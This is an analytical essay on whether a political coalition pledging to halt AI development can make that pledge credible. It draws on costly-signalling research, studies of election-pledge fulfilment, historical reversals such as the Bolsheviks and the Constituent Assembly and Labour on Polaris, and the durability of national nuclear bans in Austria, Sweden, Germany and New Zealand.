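For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a no-cost one. Its average credibility was slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance. These results fit Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. High costs clearly raised credibility for sunk costs and tied hands. The evidence for installment costs was weak, because the high-cost signal was more credible than the low-cost one but not reliably more credible than the no-cost one.

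Reducible costs were the only kind that helped when they were low. Quek tentatively suggests that this is because people find it natural for someone to want their money back. He adds that the signal may affect the sender too, since people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain of the same size. A leader with a deposit at stake may become more determined to keep her word.

A small deposit is not necessarily more convincing than a public vow. The reducible-cost threat had the lowest starting rating of the four, and at a cost of 2 it was still less credible than a tied-hands threat that cost nothing. With no cost attached, the four threats were identical in substance, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have mattered a good deal. The participants were also judging a threat of war by an imaginary country, and people may respond differently to a promise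 to hold back from something profitable.

Experienced politicians seem to react to costly signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both affected how they judged resolve. The results were less encouraging in games with real incentives that Quek ran for an earlier study. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to back down whether or not they saw the signal.

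### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Tied-hands signals usually depend on audience costs, the votes, support or reputation that leaders lose when they break a public promise. Most of the evidence comes from threats of war. In a review of that evidence, Quek reports research suggesting that audience costs matter under authoritarian governments as well as in democracies. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that is closer to a promise of restraint. Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

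Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and, as Quek notes, found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on American commitments since 1945, goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands. Leaders and their societies fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they choose commitments that leave them a way out.

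The historical evidence is hard to interpret because a penalty that deters bluffing is rarely imposed. If leaders never bluff, as in Fearon's models, historians will find few whom the public punished for it. This answer works less well against Reiter's argument, because his argument is about the kinds of promises leaders make.

A sincere coalition may also want a way out of the halt, in case researchers solve the safety problem or a rival secretly restarts development. Refusing to bind itself is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The conditions for ending the halt matter more. A coalition that would resume development only after independent scientists agreed that it was safe keeps far less freedom than one that would resume whenever its leaders thought it wise.

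Audience costs for a broken halt would also depend on why people had voted for the coalition. If a tenth of the electorate backed it only because of the halt, breaking the promise would risk losing that tenth but might win over some voters who want growth. Voters who joined for other reasons might not care. Those who did care would have to notice, which is difficult if the coalition weakens the halt in stages.

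### What a coalition could do before it wins

A coalition can make several sacrifices before it holds office. They differ in who bears the loss and when, and in whether an insincere coalition that expects to gain a lot from power would make them too.

The coalition can publish the full text of the law it intends to pass, including which activities must stop, for how long, and who may lift the ban. It loses supporters during the campaign, because some people who liked the slogan dislike the details. Breaking the promise would also hurt the coalition, because voters can compare the final law with the draft.

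An impostor would probably publish a bill too. Drafting one used to require lawyers and months of work, but AI has made it much easier to produce an impressive document. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains that signals of quality are credible only if some people find them harder to produce than others do. In its experiments, giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and startup investors 4 to 9 per cent less accurate at judging them.

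The loopholes in the bill help show whether the coalition is sincere. A bill without loopholes is worse for an impostor than for a sincere coalition, because the impostor will later have to repeal it or openly break it. An impostor will therefore want loopholes, such as a clause that lets a minister choose the starting date or a definition of "advanced AI" that no existing model meets.

A coalition that refuses money from AI companies gives up potential donations immediately and again at every election. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition that a signal must cost an impostor more than a sincere sender. AI companies have little reason to fund people who sincerely want to shut down their main business, so a sincere coalition gives up donations it would hardly have received. An impostor gives up more because it can privately hint that it will go easy on the companies.

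The gap between the two closes if companies can give through outside groups or reward the coalition after it wins. Disclosing donors would help, as would banning leaders from taking industry jobs for some years after they leave office. Leaders could also sell any AI shares they own, which would be a signal and would remove one of their own reasons to keep AI companies growing.

A coalition can show sincerity by accepting outside auditors, who could examine a party's accounts and its contacts with AI companies, or a developer's projects and plans. While it lasts, the audit inconveniences the coalition and reduces its privacy. An honest coalition loses little else, but an impostor with secret deals risks exposure and so has good reason to refuse.

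Auditors would find nothing in an impostor coalition that has made no deals and written nothing down, or in a sincere one whose leaders will change their minds in three years. The coalition might also dismiss the auditors once it wins. Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those it may stop bearing, and notes that the second kind may need the support of tied hands. An audit agreed before an election is of the second kind unless a contract or law makes it hard to end.

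**Signing resignation letters.** Candidates could give signed letters of resignation to a trustee, who would submit them only if the coalition broke its promise. The leaders would then lose office personally, and this penalty grows with the prize. An impostor that wants office in order to control AI would lose that control too, however valuable it had become. If the letters removed its leaders within three months, it would keep only what it could gain in that time.

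An impostor would still sign the resignation letters if it expected them to fail. A court or parliament might refuse to accept a resignation written years earlier, and then the leaders would face only embarrassment for breaking the promise. The trustee has to be independent of the party, and the letters have to define a breach precisely, or the leaders will argue that their new policy is still a halt. Anyone who joins the leadership later has to sign too, or the coalition can break its promise through people who never made it.

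**Posting bonds.** A bond is money or property that a third party holds and the promiser forfeits if it breaks its word. The coalition pays at the start and recovers the bond by keeping its promise, which makes this a reducible cost. A big enough bond would restrain an impostor, but in the example above it would have to be worth 100, and few movements could raise that much before winning anything. An established company could post a much larger bond than such a movement could. If donors put up the money, the leaders could break the promise without losing their own.

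Patell and Guest, who discuss such deposits between states, identify three difficulties:

- *When to return it.* If the promiser gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat afterwards. They suggest depositing something the owner can use without possessing, such as AI chips in a foreign country that it operates remotely. The host could hold the chips indefinitely, and seize or destroy them after a breach.
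- *How much to ask for.* New wealth from AI could make any fixed sum trivial, so the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.
- *How to keep it safe.* A sufficiently powerful state could take the deposit back by force. The holder can reduce this risk by destroying it as soon as it detects a breach.

Chips held abroad would work better as a bond for a developer that promises pacing than for one that promises a halt. A developer that promises pacing could go on using the chips within agreed limits. Under a halt, the host would have to make sure that nobody used them to train more capable models, and a developer that had truly stopped would need them less, so it would lose less if the host destroyed them. A government elected to impose a halt also has a problem if the bond is held in its own country, because it could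 pass a law to take it back.

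## Movements that dropped their pledges in office

Parties keep more of their promises than most people think. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 democracies with what governments did afterwards. Parties that took office carried out a clear majority of their pledges at least in part, and some carried out well over 80 per cent. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey the paper cites, more people disagreed than agreed that the MPs they elect try to keep their promises.

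Judging by these figures, a coalition that wins office after promising to halt AI will probably act on the promise to some extent. How far it will go is harder to predict, because the average includes many pledges that were far easier to keep than this one.

### What the averages include

The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the party had carried it out. "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify, and a promise that humans will keep control of AI probably would not either. They graded each pledge as fully kept, partly kept or not kept. When researchers independently graded the same 40 pledges, they agreed 93 per cent of the time.

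Schneider and Thomson's *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, which uses the same data, gives the example of a party that partly keeps its pledge by cutting a tax rate from 25 to 23 per cent after promising to cut it to 20. By that standard, a government that promised to halt AI but only slowed it a little would have partly kept its promise.

The fullest breakdown is in a 2016 manuscript of the study, which has a slightly smaller sample. In it, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) report that governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent. The rate was 86 per cent for British parties, which all governed alone with a majority. According to Schneider and Thomson, it was 57 per cent for Dutch parties, which always shared power.

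Parties governing alone were more likely to keep their pledges than parties sharing power, even after the researchers allowed for economic growth and how long each government lasted. The odds that a party in a majority coalition would keep a given pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the coalition party would have about a 58 per cent chance. Single-party governments without a majority in parliament were just as likely to keep their pledges as those with one.

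In coalition governments, the odds of keeping a pledge were 85 per cent higher for the prime minister's party than for its partners. The odds nearly doubled when another governing party had made a similar pledge. Holding the relevant ministry made no detectable difference. A small party that wants to halt AI might therefore do better to persuade its likely partners to adopt the pledge before the election than to bargain for the technology ministry afterwards.

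The odds that a party kept a pledge were about half as high if it had never governed as if it was already in office when it made the pledge, though this difference was not reliable among coalition governments alone. Thomson and colleagues suggest that a party that doesn't expect to govern may be more willing to promise things that are hard to do. Almost any movement formed to stop AI would be new to government.

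Governments also find it much easier to leave things as they are. Governing parties kept 89 per cent of their pledges to preserve the status quo, but about 56 per cent of their pledges to change something. Although a halt would freeze AI at its present level, it is a pledge to change something, at least at the start, because companies are already building more capable models and a government would have to pass and enforce laws to make them stop.

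Another limit of the study, which matters more for AI, is that it counts each pledge once and does not measure what a party stood to gain by breaking it. The gain from breaking a pledge to halt AI could keep growing after the election.

### Outside pressure and forgiving voters

Schneider and Thomson found that governing parties keep fewer promises when their country is more deeply tied into the world economy. They describe three ways this happens. Economic shocks arrive after the election, as when a recession pushed President George H. W. Bush to break his promise of no new taxes. Treaties turn out to forbid what the party promised. Companies and investors lobby against the pledge or threaten to leave. France's Socialists won the 1981 election on nationalization and redistribution, then turned to policies that suited international financiers better. AI developers could also threaten to leave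 a country that promised to halt AI.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider 2026) describes an American survey experiment in which people punished a politician who broke a clear promise, even after researchers explained the international constraints that made it hard to keep. They punished less when the promise was vague, so a party has a reason to promise "responsible AI" without saying which training runs it would stop.

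Voters may be more forgiving when the obstacle is another party. *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments* (Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in Finland and Germany in which people more readily accepted an unkept pledge when other parties in the government had stood in the way. The countries and methods differ, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds, a leader who abandons a halt would do better to blame her coalition partners than China.

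None of these studies follows a movement that dropped the pledge it was known for. Four parties did so between 1917 and 1994, and their cases show more closely how it happens.

### The Bolsheviks, 1917–18

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in Petrograd on 7 November 1917 by the modern calendar. That day, Lenin promised in the proclamation *To Workers, Soldiers, and Peasants!* that the new government would convene the Constituent Assembly on time. Voters across Russia were to elect this body to decide how the country would be governed. Liberals and socialists had both wanted it since the February Revolution, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Constituent Assembly*.

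The next day the new rulers made another popular change. The Provisional Government that they had just overthrown, under Alexander Kerensky, had restored the death penalty for soldiers at the front. The Second All-Russia Congress of Soviets' *Decree on Abolishment of Capital Punishment* (1917) ended it in a single sentence. (Soviets were councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, and the Bolsheviks claimed to rule on their behalf.)

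The Bolsheviks at first kept their promise about the Assembly. On 9 November Sovnarkom, the new cabinet, issued its *Decree on Elections for the Constituent Assembly* (1917), which ordered that the vote go ahead on the 25th. The Bolsheviks lost, winning about ten million of 42 million votes, or 24 per cent, while the Socialist-Revolutionaries, the party of the peasants, won about half. Siegelbaum notes that the election nevertheless gave Lenin valuable time, because many of his opponents assumed that his government was temporary like the others and waited for it to pass.

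In *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* (1917), which *Pravda* published on 26 December, Lenin explained why he would not be bound by the election result. He argued that the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the revolution and that the Socialist-Revolutionaries had since split, so the party's voters had never been able to choose between the wing that supported the Bolsheviks and the wing that opposed them. He also argued that civil war had begun, that soviets were a higher form of democracy, and that the interests of the revolution outranked the Assembly's formal rights. He warned that "any attempt to tie the hands of Soviet power" in the struggle would help its enemies.

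The point about the split was fair, and Lenin did propose new elections. But he also required the Assembly to recognise Soviet power and accept Soviet policies on peace, land and industry, which would have left it little to decide.

The Constituent Assembly met once, on 18 January 1918, and Red Guards stopped it from meeting again. The soviets' Central Executive Committee then dissolved it, with two members voting against and five abstaining, according to a note to Lenin's draft of the decree (1918). Russia's voters had no further chance to punish the Bolsheviks at a free national election. Some of the Assembly's leaders set up a rival government on the Volga, but it attracted little popular support, and the anti-Bolshevik Admiral Alexander Kolchak overthrew it in November 1918.

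The ban on executions lasted fifteen weeks. On 21 February, with the German army advancing, the cabinet issued Lenin's decree (1918), which ordered its forces to shoot German spies on the spot, along with profiteers, hooligans and "counter-revolutionary agitators". The next day the Cheka, the new political police, told local soviets to find and shoot members of counter-revolutionary organisations, an order printed as *Arrest and Shooting of Counter Revolutionaries* (1918). Later that year, after assassins had killed two leading Bolsheviks and wounded Lenin, the interior commissar complained that there had been too few serious repressions and ordered more in *Intensification of the Red Terror* (1918).

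The German advance was a new danger, and many governments have executed spies in wartime, but that does not explain why the decree also covered hooligans and agitators. Lenin may never have accepted the original pledge. According to the introduction to Maximoff's *The Guillotine at Work*, he was furious that the Bolsheviks had abolished the death penalty in his absence, and asked how anyone could make a revolution without executions. The book is an anarchist's attack on the Bolsheviks, and its introduction relies on Leon Trotsky's description of Lenin's reaction. If the story is true, outsiders judging the pledge in November 1917 would have been wrong to assume that the party's most powerful member agreed with it.

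### Labour and the Polaris missiles, 1964

In December 1962 Britain's Conservative government agreed to buy Polaris, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, from the United States. In its manifesto for the October 1964 election, Labour argued that the weapon would be neither independent nor British and would deter nobody, and promised to propose "re-negotiation" of the agreement. Voters who wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons could easily take this as a promise to cancel Polaris, though Labour had not quite said so.

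Labour won the 1964 election with a majority of four seats. Harold Wilson became prime minister on 16 October, the day China exploded its first atomic bomb. In November, Wilson and a few senior ministers decided to continue with Polaris, and the Cabinet agreed later that month. The government cut the planned fleet from five submarines to four. Wilson also offered to place them in an Atlantic Nuclear Force shared with Britain's allies, but the allies never set it up.

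Ministers justified the decision partly by how far the work had progressed when they took office. But Denis Healey, the defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs, *The Time of My Life* (1989), that the navy could still have turned the unfinished vessels into ordinary attack submarines at no extra cost. He recalled that when he told Wilson and the foreign secretary, they asked him to keep it from the rest of the Cabinet, because Wilson wanted to argue that the programme had passed the point of no return, and he agreed.

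Labour's anti-nuclear MPs were in the best position to punish Wilson. His majority was only four, so a handful of them could have brought him down, but that would have returned the Conservatives, who had bought the missiles, to power. Wilson called another election in March 1966 and won a majority of nearly 100. The result is weak evidence that voters approved of Polaris, since neither main party was offering to scrap it. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

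### Spain's Socialists and NATO, 1982–86

Spain joined NATO, the Western military alliance, in May 1982, under a centre-right government. The Socialists had campaigned against joining with the slogan *OTAN, de entrada no*, roughly "NATO, to begin with, no". Before the October election, they promised to freeze Spain's military integration into the alliance and hold a referendum on membership. They won 202 of the 350 seats in the lower house, and Felipe González became prime minister.

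González froze the integration. But in October 1984 he told parliament that Spain should stay in the alliance, under certain conditions, and his party's congress backed him that December. Two things had changed. Spain was already a member, and leaving its allies would have drawbacks that never joining would not have had. It was also negotiating to join the European Community, most of whose members belonged to NATO. Spain signed the accession treaty in June 1985.

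González kept his promise to hold a referendum, which gave voters a chance to punish him. On 12 March 1986, Spaniards voted on staying in NATO under three conditions: Spain would remain outside the integrated military command, allow no nuclear weapons on its soil, and gradually reduce the American military presence. About 52.5 per cent of voters chose yes and about 40 per cent chose no, on a turnout of 59 per cent. In June the Socialists won a second absolute majority, with 184 seats.

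Of the four reversals, this one has the best claim to democratic approval, because González argued openly for his new position and the voters could have rejected it. But he had warned that somebody else would have to deal with the consequences of a "no", so voters who liked the government but disliked NATO had to weigh the two against each other. The main conservative party supported membership but told its followers to abstain. A later conservative government also undid part of the bargain by withdrawing Spain's objection to the integrated command, and Spain took its full place there in 1999.

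### Japan's Socialists and the armed forces, 1994

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and forbids the country to maintain armed forces. For decades the Japan Socialist Party held that the Self-Defense Forces, which function as Japan's military, were therefore unconstitutional, and that the country should be unarmed and neutral. The party spent nearly forty years in opposition to the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which supported both the Self-Defense Forces and the alliance with the United States.

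In June 1994 the LDP, which had lost power the year before, offered the Socialists the premiership if they would govern with it. The Socialist leader, Tomiichi Murayama, became prime minister on 30 June, with the LDP holding about three times as many seats as his party. On 20 July he told parliament that the Self-Defense Forces were constitutional. He also promised to keep the security treaty with the United States. A special party convention accepted the change in September.

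Murayama argued that the end of the Cold War had made unarmed neutrality obsolete and that forces limited to the minimum needed for self-defence did not breach the constitution. The argument had some merit, and many Japanese had accepted the forces long before his party did. But the Cold War had ended several years before he took office, and the party had not changed its position in that time. The difference in July 1994 was that he commanded the forces himself and depended on the LDP for his job.

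In return, Murayama was able to apologise on behalf of the government for Japan's colonial rule and aggression in August 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Japan's surrender. But his party fell from 70 of the 511 seats in the lower house in 1993 to 15 of 500 in October 1996, when it ran under a new name after many of its members had left for another party. A new electoral system that hurt smaller parties caused some of that loss, so the fall does not measure how angry voters were about the Self-Defense Forces.

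### Why the leaders changed course

These four hand-picked failures can show how a reversal may come about, but not how often movements abandon the pledge that defines them. Nor can they prove that a pressure found in all four causes reversals, because governments that kept their word may have felt it too. New Zealand, for instance, kept its nuclear-free law in the 1980s despite American objections. All four parties were on the left, and none stood to gain the kind of dominance that some people expect from advanced AI.

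None of the four parties changed course because of a change of leader. Lenin, Wilson and González each led their party both when it made the pledge and when it broke it, and Murayama had led his for nine months before he became prime minister. Three of the reversals came early. Murayama reversed his party's position within three weeks of taking office, Wilson within six, and Lenin dissolved the Assembly after ten. González took nearly two years. The calculations above spread the risk of a change of aims evenly over the years, so they would have missed most of this. A coalition that means to halt AI may face its hardest test in its first few months in office.

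When Wilson took office, the Polaris submarines were already under construction, and when González took office, Spain was already in NATO. A government elected to halt AI would likewise inherit half-built data centres, and their owners would tell it that stopping would waste the money already spent. Sometimes that will be true, but the Polaris case shows why others should check the claim. The submarines could have been put to another use, and Wilson preferred that his colleagues not know.

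**Secret information.** New ministers learn things they could not have known in opposition, and these may justify a reversal. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the evidence is secret. In the Polaris case, the secret was a reason to keep the promise, yet the ministers who hid it could still claim that what they knew justified breaking it. A government could likewise say that intelligence about a rival's AI project had forced it to reverse its policy, and voters could not check the claim. One remedy is to agree before the election who else may see the evidence, such as a parliamentary committee that includes opposition members.

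**Bargains with partners.** Murayama was prime minister, a post that usually helps a coalition party keep its pledges, but he still gave up his party's best-known one. The larger partner could end his government at any time. The comparative study reports an average, and prime ministers' parties are normally the largest in their governments, so his case does not contradict it. A small party that promises to halt AI could make a poor bargain by accepting the premiership if its partners want AI to grow.

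**Fear of rivals.** The Bolsheviks brought back executions as the German army advanced, and Harold Wilson took office on the day China tested its first nuclear weapon. Both dangers were real, but a real rival can be used to justify almost any measure, including ones that have little to do with it. A coalition could limit this by naming in advance the developments abroad that would end a halt, so that it could not cite foreign competition in general.

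**Removing those who could punish.** The other three governments left their critics in place. Spanish voters could have voted no, Labour MPs could have rebelled, and Japanese voters did desert the Socialists, though only after Murayama had got what he wanted from office. The Bolsheviks shut down the Constituent Assembly, which could have replaced them. They kept their promise to hold the election while their grip on power was weak, then broke their word about the Assembly once they were strong enough to do so with little risk. This is a domestic case of the power shift that worried Patell and Guest.

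A government that controlled the most capable AI might sideline a parliament without sending soldiers to close it. It could use its power over secrecy and inspections to weaken its critics gradually, or keep postponing its reporting deadline, and each step would look like ordinary administration.

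## National bans on nuclear technology that lasted or were reversed

Popular movements in Austria, Sweden, Germany and New Zealand won promises from their governments to give up some use of nuclear technology. Austria and New Zealand have kept theirs for more than forty years. Sweden let its promise lapse. Germany loosened its promise in 2010, tightened it again the next year and closed its last reactors in 2023. These promises became law or official policy, unlike the pledges that Wilson and Murayama dropped within weeks, so they show what happens to a promise over decades.

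### Austria

Austria began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf in April 1972. All three parties in parliament favoured nuclear power, and the government planned at least three plants. By 1976 local protests had grown into a national movement. In 1978 the Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, could not get the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for switching the plant on, so he called a referendum. He also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote against the plant.

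On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The vote rejected only a law approving the plant, and Kreisky and his colleagues feared that the owners would sue for an operating licence. In December parliament therefore unanimously passed a ban, published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (1978). Its two operative sentences forbid anyone to build a plant in Austria that generates electricity by nuclear fission, or to start up one that already exists.

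A simple majority could have repealed this law. But a year later MPs unanimously resolved that it should change only if two-thirds of parliament passed a bill and voters then approved the bill in a new referendum. The resolution could not legally bind later parliaments, but politicians treated it as binding.

Bayer searched the parliamentary record up to 1986 for *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* and found that Austria's argument over nuclear power went on until the Chernobyl disaster, although Austrians often remember 1978 as the moment the country turned against it. Politicians in both big parties kept looking for a way to open the country's nuclear plant, and its owners kept it ready to start. Polls in the early 1980s moved in favour of nuclear power. In 1980 about 421,000 people signed a petition to repeal the ban, while 147,000 signed one to put it in the constitution.

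In March 1985 three Socialist MPs proposed a second referendum on nuclear power (Heindl, Köck and Resch, 1985, *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie*). A yes vote would end the ban, and a no vote would make it part of the constitution. The MPs argued that experts had settled the safety questions and that the Soviet Union had offered to take the spent fuel. The motion got 91 votes to 90, about 30 short of the two-thirds it needed. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, although many of its members wanted the plant. Bayer finds it plausible that the party's leaders did not want the Socialists to claim a victory.

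The owners then began to sell off the plant. Thirteen months after the vote, the reactor at Chernobyl exploded and the government gave up on Zwentendorf. A rule that parliament had imposed on itself, with no legal force, may have preserved the ban until an accident made it popular. The vote is not a clean test of the rule's effect, because some MPs might have voted differently if a simple majority had been enough, and the public would still have had to agree to lift the ban.

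*After the referendum*, a page on the plant's own website, puts Zwentendorf's total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion. The operating company demanded compensation and won in a regional court in 1984. The constitutional court, the VfGH (1986), then upheld the ban without compensation because only public bodies had lost money. The federal electricity company owned half of the operating company and seven provincial electricity companies owned the rest, so no private investor was left with a grievance and a reason to lobby for repeal.

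The ban entered the constitution in 1999 through a law for a nuclear-free Austria, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), which also forbids nuclear weapons and restricts the transport of fissile material. Repeal now requires two-thirds of MPs, but nobody in parliament seems to be seeking it. On 23 April 2026, MPs unanimously backed continuing the anti-nuclear course, including opposition to the small modular reactors that other countries hope to build, according to the Nationalrat's *75. Sitzung* (2026).

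### Sweden

When Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, it had six working reactors and was completing six more. All three options on the ballot would have ended nuclear power eventually. Two would have let the country finish all twelve reactors and phase them out as its need for electricity allowed, while the third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. The two slower options won about 58 per cent of the vote between them, and parliament set 2010 as the end date. By 1985, all twelve reactors were working.

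The promise cost almost nothing at first, and politicians backed away from it when carrying it out became expensive. After Chernobyl the Swedish government planned to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it abandoned the plan in 1991 because industry and trade unions were worried about electricity prices. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline but agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, which the Danish government had long wanted shut. They closed in 1999 and 2005, and the Swedish state compensated the owner, partly with a stake in another nuclear plant.

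In 1987 Sweden also made it a crime to draw up designs or calculate costs in order to build a reactor in the country. Critics called this the "thought ban", and parliament repealed it in 2006. The law is one of the few precedents for banning early work on a technology, which a halt to AI research would also have to do.

The Centre Party led the campaign against nuclear power but gave way twice in government. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 after promising to end nuclear power, and soon let a newly built reactor start up. In 2009 the party was a junior partner in a centre-right government and agreed that power companies could replace old reactors with new ones. Parliament approved this by 174 votes to 172 in June 2010, the year the last reactor was due to close.

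Six reactors still produce about 30 per cent of Sweden's electricity in 2026. Politicians shut two of the six reactors that have closed. The owners shut the other four between 2015 and 2020 because the reactors were losing money, partly due to a tax on them. In 2023 parliament changed its target from fully renewable to fossil-free electricity, which allows nuclear power, and it has since lifted the limit of ten reactors.

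### Germany

Germany's Greens grew partly out of protests against nuclear plants. In 1998 they entered the national government with the Social Democrats, who negotiated an exit with the power companies rather than ordering one. Under the agreement of June 2000, each reactor could produce a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years. The companies accepted this without compensation, and the government promised not to disrupt the plants in the meantime. Parliament turned the deal into law in 2002 and banned new plants.

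Germany's slow nuclear phase-out gave the power companies time to wait for a friendlier government. The Christian Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats had opposed the phase-out law, and after winning the 2009 election they extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. One estimate put the companies' extra profits at around €73 billion.

The extension had been in force for three months when the reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in March 2011. The Christian Democratic chancellor, Angela Merkel, ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. Two weeks later the Greens won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that her party had governed for 58 years. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all seventeen reactors, eight immediately and each of the others by a fixed date, the last in 2022.

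Germany's wavering made its exit from nuclear power more expensive. The companies had accepted the first exit without compensation, but they went to court over the second. In 2016 the constitutional court ruled that the state owed them some compensation for electricity they could no longer produce and for money they had invested because they trusted the extension. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, more than half of which went to Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns.

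After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, a government that included the Greens kept the last three reactors running for three and a half months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023. The Christian Democrats, who had switched to supporting the exit in 2011, wanted to run the reactors for longer, and many of them now regard the exit as a mistake. They have led the government again since 2025, but as of 2026 Germany has no active plans to restart any reactor, and the owners have been dismantling them.

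### New Zealand

New Zealand had no nuclear weapons or power stations to give up. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election after promising to turn away nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Keeping the promise meant refusing ships from an ally, the United States, which would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In February 1985 Lange's government refused a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, a destroyer that could carry them.

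Within days, the United States cut military and intelligence ties. In 1986 it suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty between the two countries and Australia. New Zealand's armed forces lost training and exercises with the Americans, and its diplomats lost standing in Washington. But the United States did not cut off trade, so the policy did not cost most voters money. Public support for the policy grew stronger after July 1985, when French agents killed a photographer by sinking the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. The Greenpeace ship had been due to protest against French nuclear tests.

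A 1987 Act made the policy law. It bars nuclear-powered ships and allows the prime minister to admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. It does not forbid nuclear power stations on land. Parliament's single chamber could repeal the Act by a simple majority on any sitting day.

The National Party, the main opposition, at first opposed the policy. In March 1990, months before an election it expected to win, it announced it would keep the Act, and its defence spokesman resigned the post in protest. National won and kept its word, even after a committee it had appointed concluded in 1992 that nuclear-powered ships were safe. In 2004 a later National leader, Don Brash, reportedly told visiting American senators that the ban would be "gone by lunchtime" if he took office. Labour used the remark against him, and he lost the next election.

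The United States gradually restored most of the military ties. In November 2016 the destroyer USS *Sampson* became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years, after a National Party prime minister concluded that it complied with the Act. The Act was still in force in 2026.

### What separates the lasting bans

| | Austria | Sweden | Germany | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
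| Form of the promise | Referendum, statute, then constitutional law | Advisory referendum and a target date | Deal with power companies, then statutes | Election pledge, then statute |
| Working reactors to close | None | 6 at the vote, later 12 | 19 in 2000, 17 in 2011 | None |
| Who bore the cost | Publicly owned power companies | Taxpayers, for two reactors | Power companies, then partly taxpayers | Armed forces and diplomats |
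| Main rival party | Accepted the ban after 1986 | Never fully accepted it | Accepted it in 2011, later regretted it | Accepted it in 1990 |
| Majority needed for repeal | Two-thirds, by custom from 1979 and by law from 1999 | Simple | Simple | Simple |
| Position in 2026 | Ban in force | Repealed | All reactors closed | Ban in force |

The number of votes needed for repeal only partly explains which bans lasted. New Zealand's Act has lasted since 1987 with no special protection against repeal, while Austria's ban was in most danger when the two-thirds rule was only a custom. That rule probably helped protect the ban in 1985, but repeal was already unlikely by the time the rule became law in 1999.

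The two countries with no working reactors to close kept their promises without interruption. Nobody in Austria worked at a running reactor or had an electricity bill that depended on one. In Sweden, each year of operation gave workers, towns and factories more reason to want the reactors to keep running. Germany did close working, profitable plants, but only on its second attempt, after a nuclear accident.

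Rival parties came to support the bans for different reasons. New Zealand's National Party wanted to win an election, while Austria's People's Party and Germany's Christian Democrats moved after a disaster abroad. An accident does not always have this effect. Chernobyl also alarmed Swedes, because the fallout reached them early, but their government's plan for early closures lasted only until 1991. Germany's law set a closing date for every reactor and passed within four months of Fukushima, before the alarm could fade.

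Bans also seem more likely to last when a country takes the losses early. By 1990 New Zealand had already lost its alliance, and repealing the Act would have lost National votes without any certainty that the United States would quickly restore the alliance. Austria had already written off its plant. Sweden put off nearly all of the losses for a generation, so the politicians who won credit for the promise would not have had to carry it out themselves.

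However, four cases are too few to separate these causes, and the lasting bans may simply have required little sacrifice. Austria had plenty of hydroelectric power and could import electricity from its neighbours, some of it nuclear. New Zealand was far from any likely enemy.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

A halt to AI development would resemble the Austrian ban in that developers would lose their next model but could keep running their existing ones. A finished model that its developer has not released is a close match for Zwentendorf. AI also resembles Swedish nuclear power, because people already use it widely and it earns large revenues. Advocates who also want to withdraw models already in use would therefore face Sweden's problem, with many more users affected.

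The Austrian case is less encouraging financially, because public bodies owned Zwentendorf, whereas private investors own most leading AI developers and have funded them in the expectation of better models. A government that halted AI would probably face claims like those of the German power companies, but far larger. It could limit these claims by not granting developers long-term rights before the halt, since Germany owed part of its compensation to companies that had relied on a promise of longer operation.

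The Austrian ban also became easier to keep over time, because the owners sold the fuel, the engineers found other work, and the plant became less worth starting. A halt to AI could become harder to keep each year, because if chips and training methods kept improving, anyone who resumed would get a more capable model for less money. A coalition could try to restrict research into better methods too, as Sweden restricted reactor design. But a better training method is useful to anyone with enough chips, whereas a cost estimate for a reactor is of little use without a building site.

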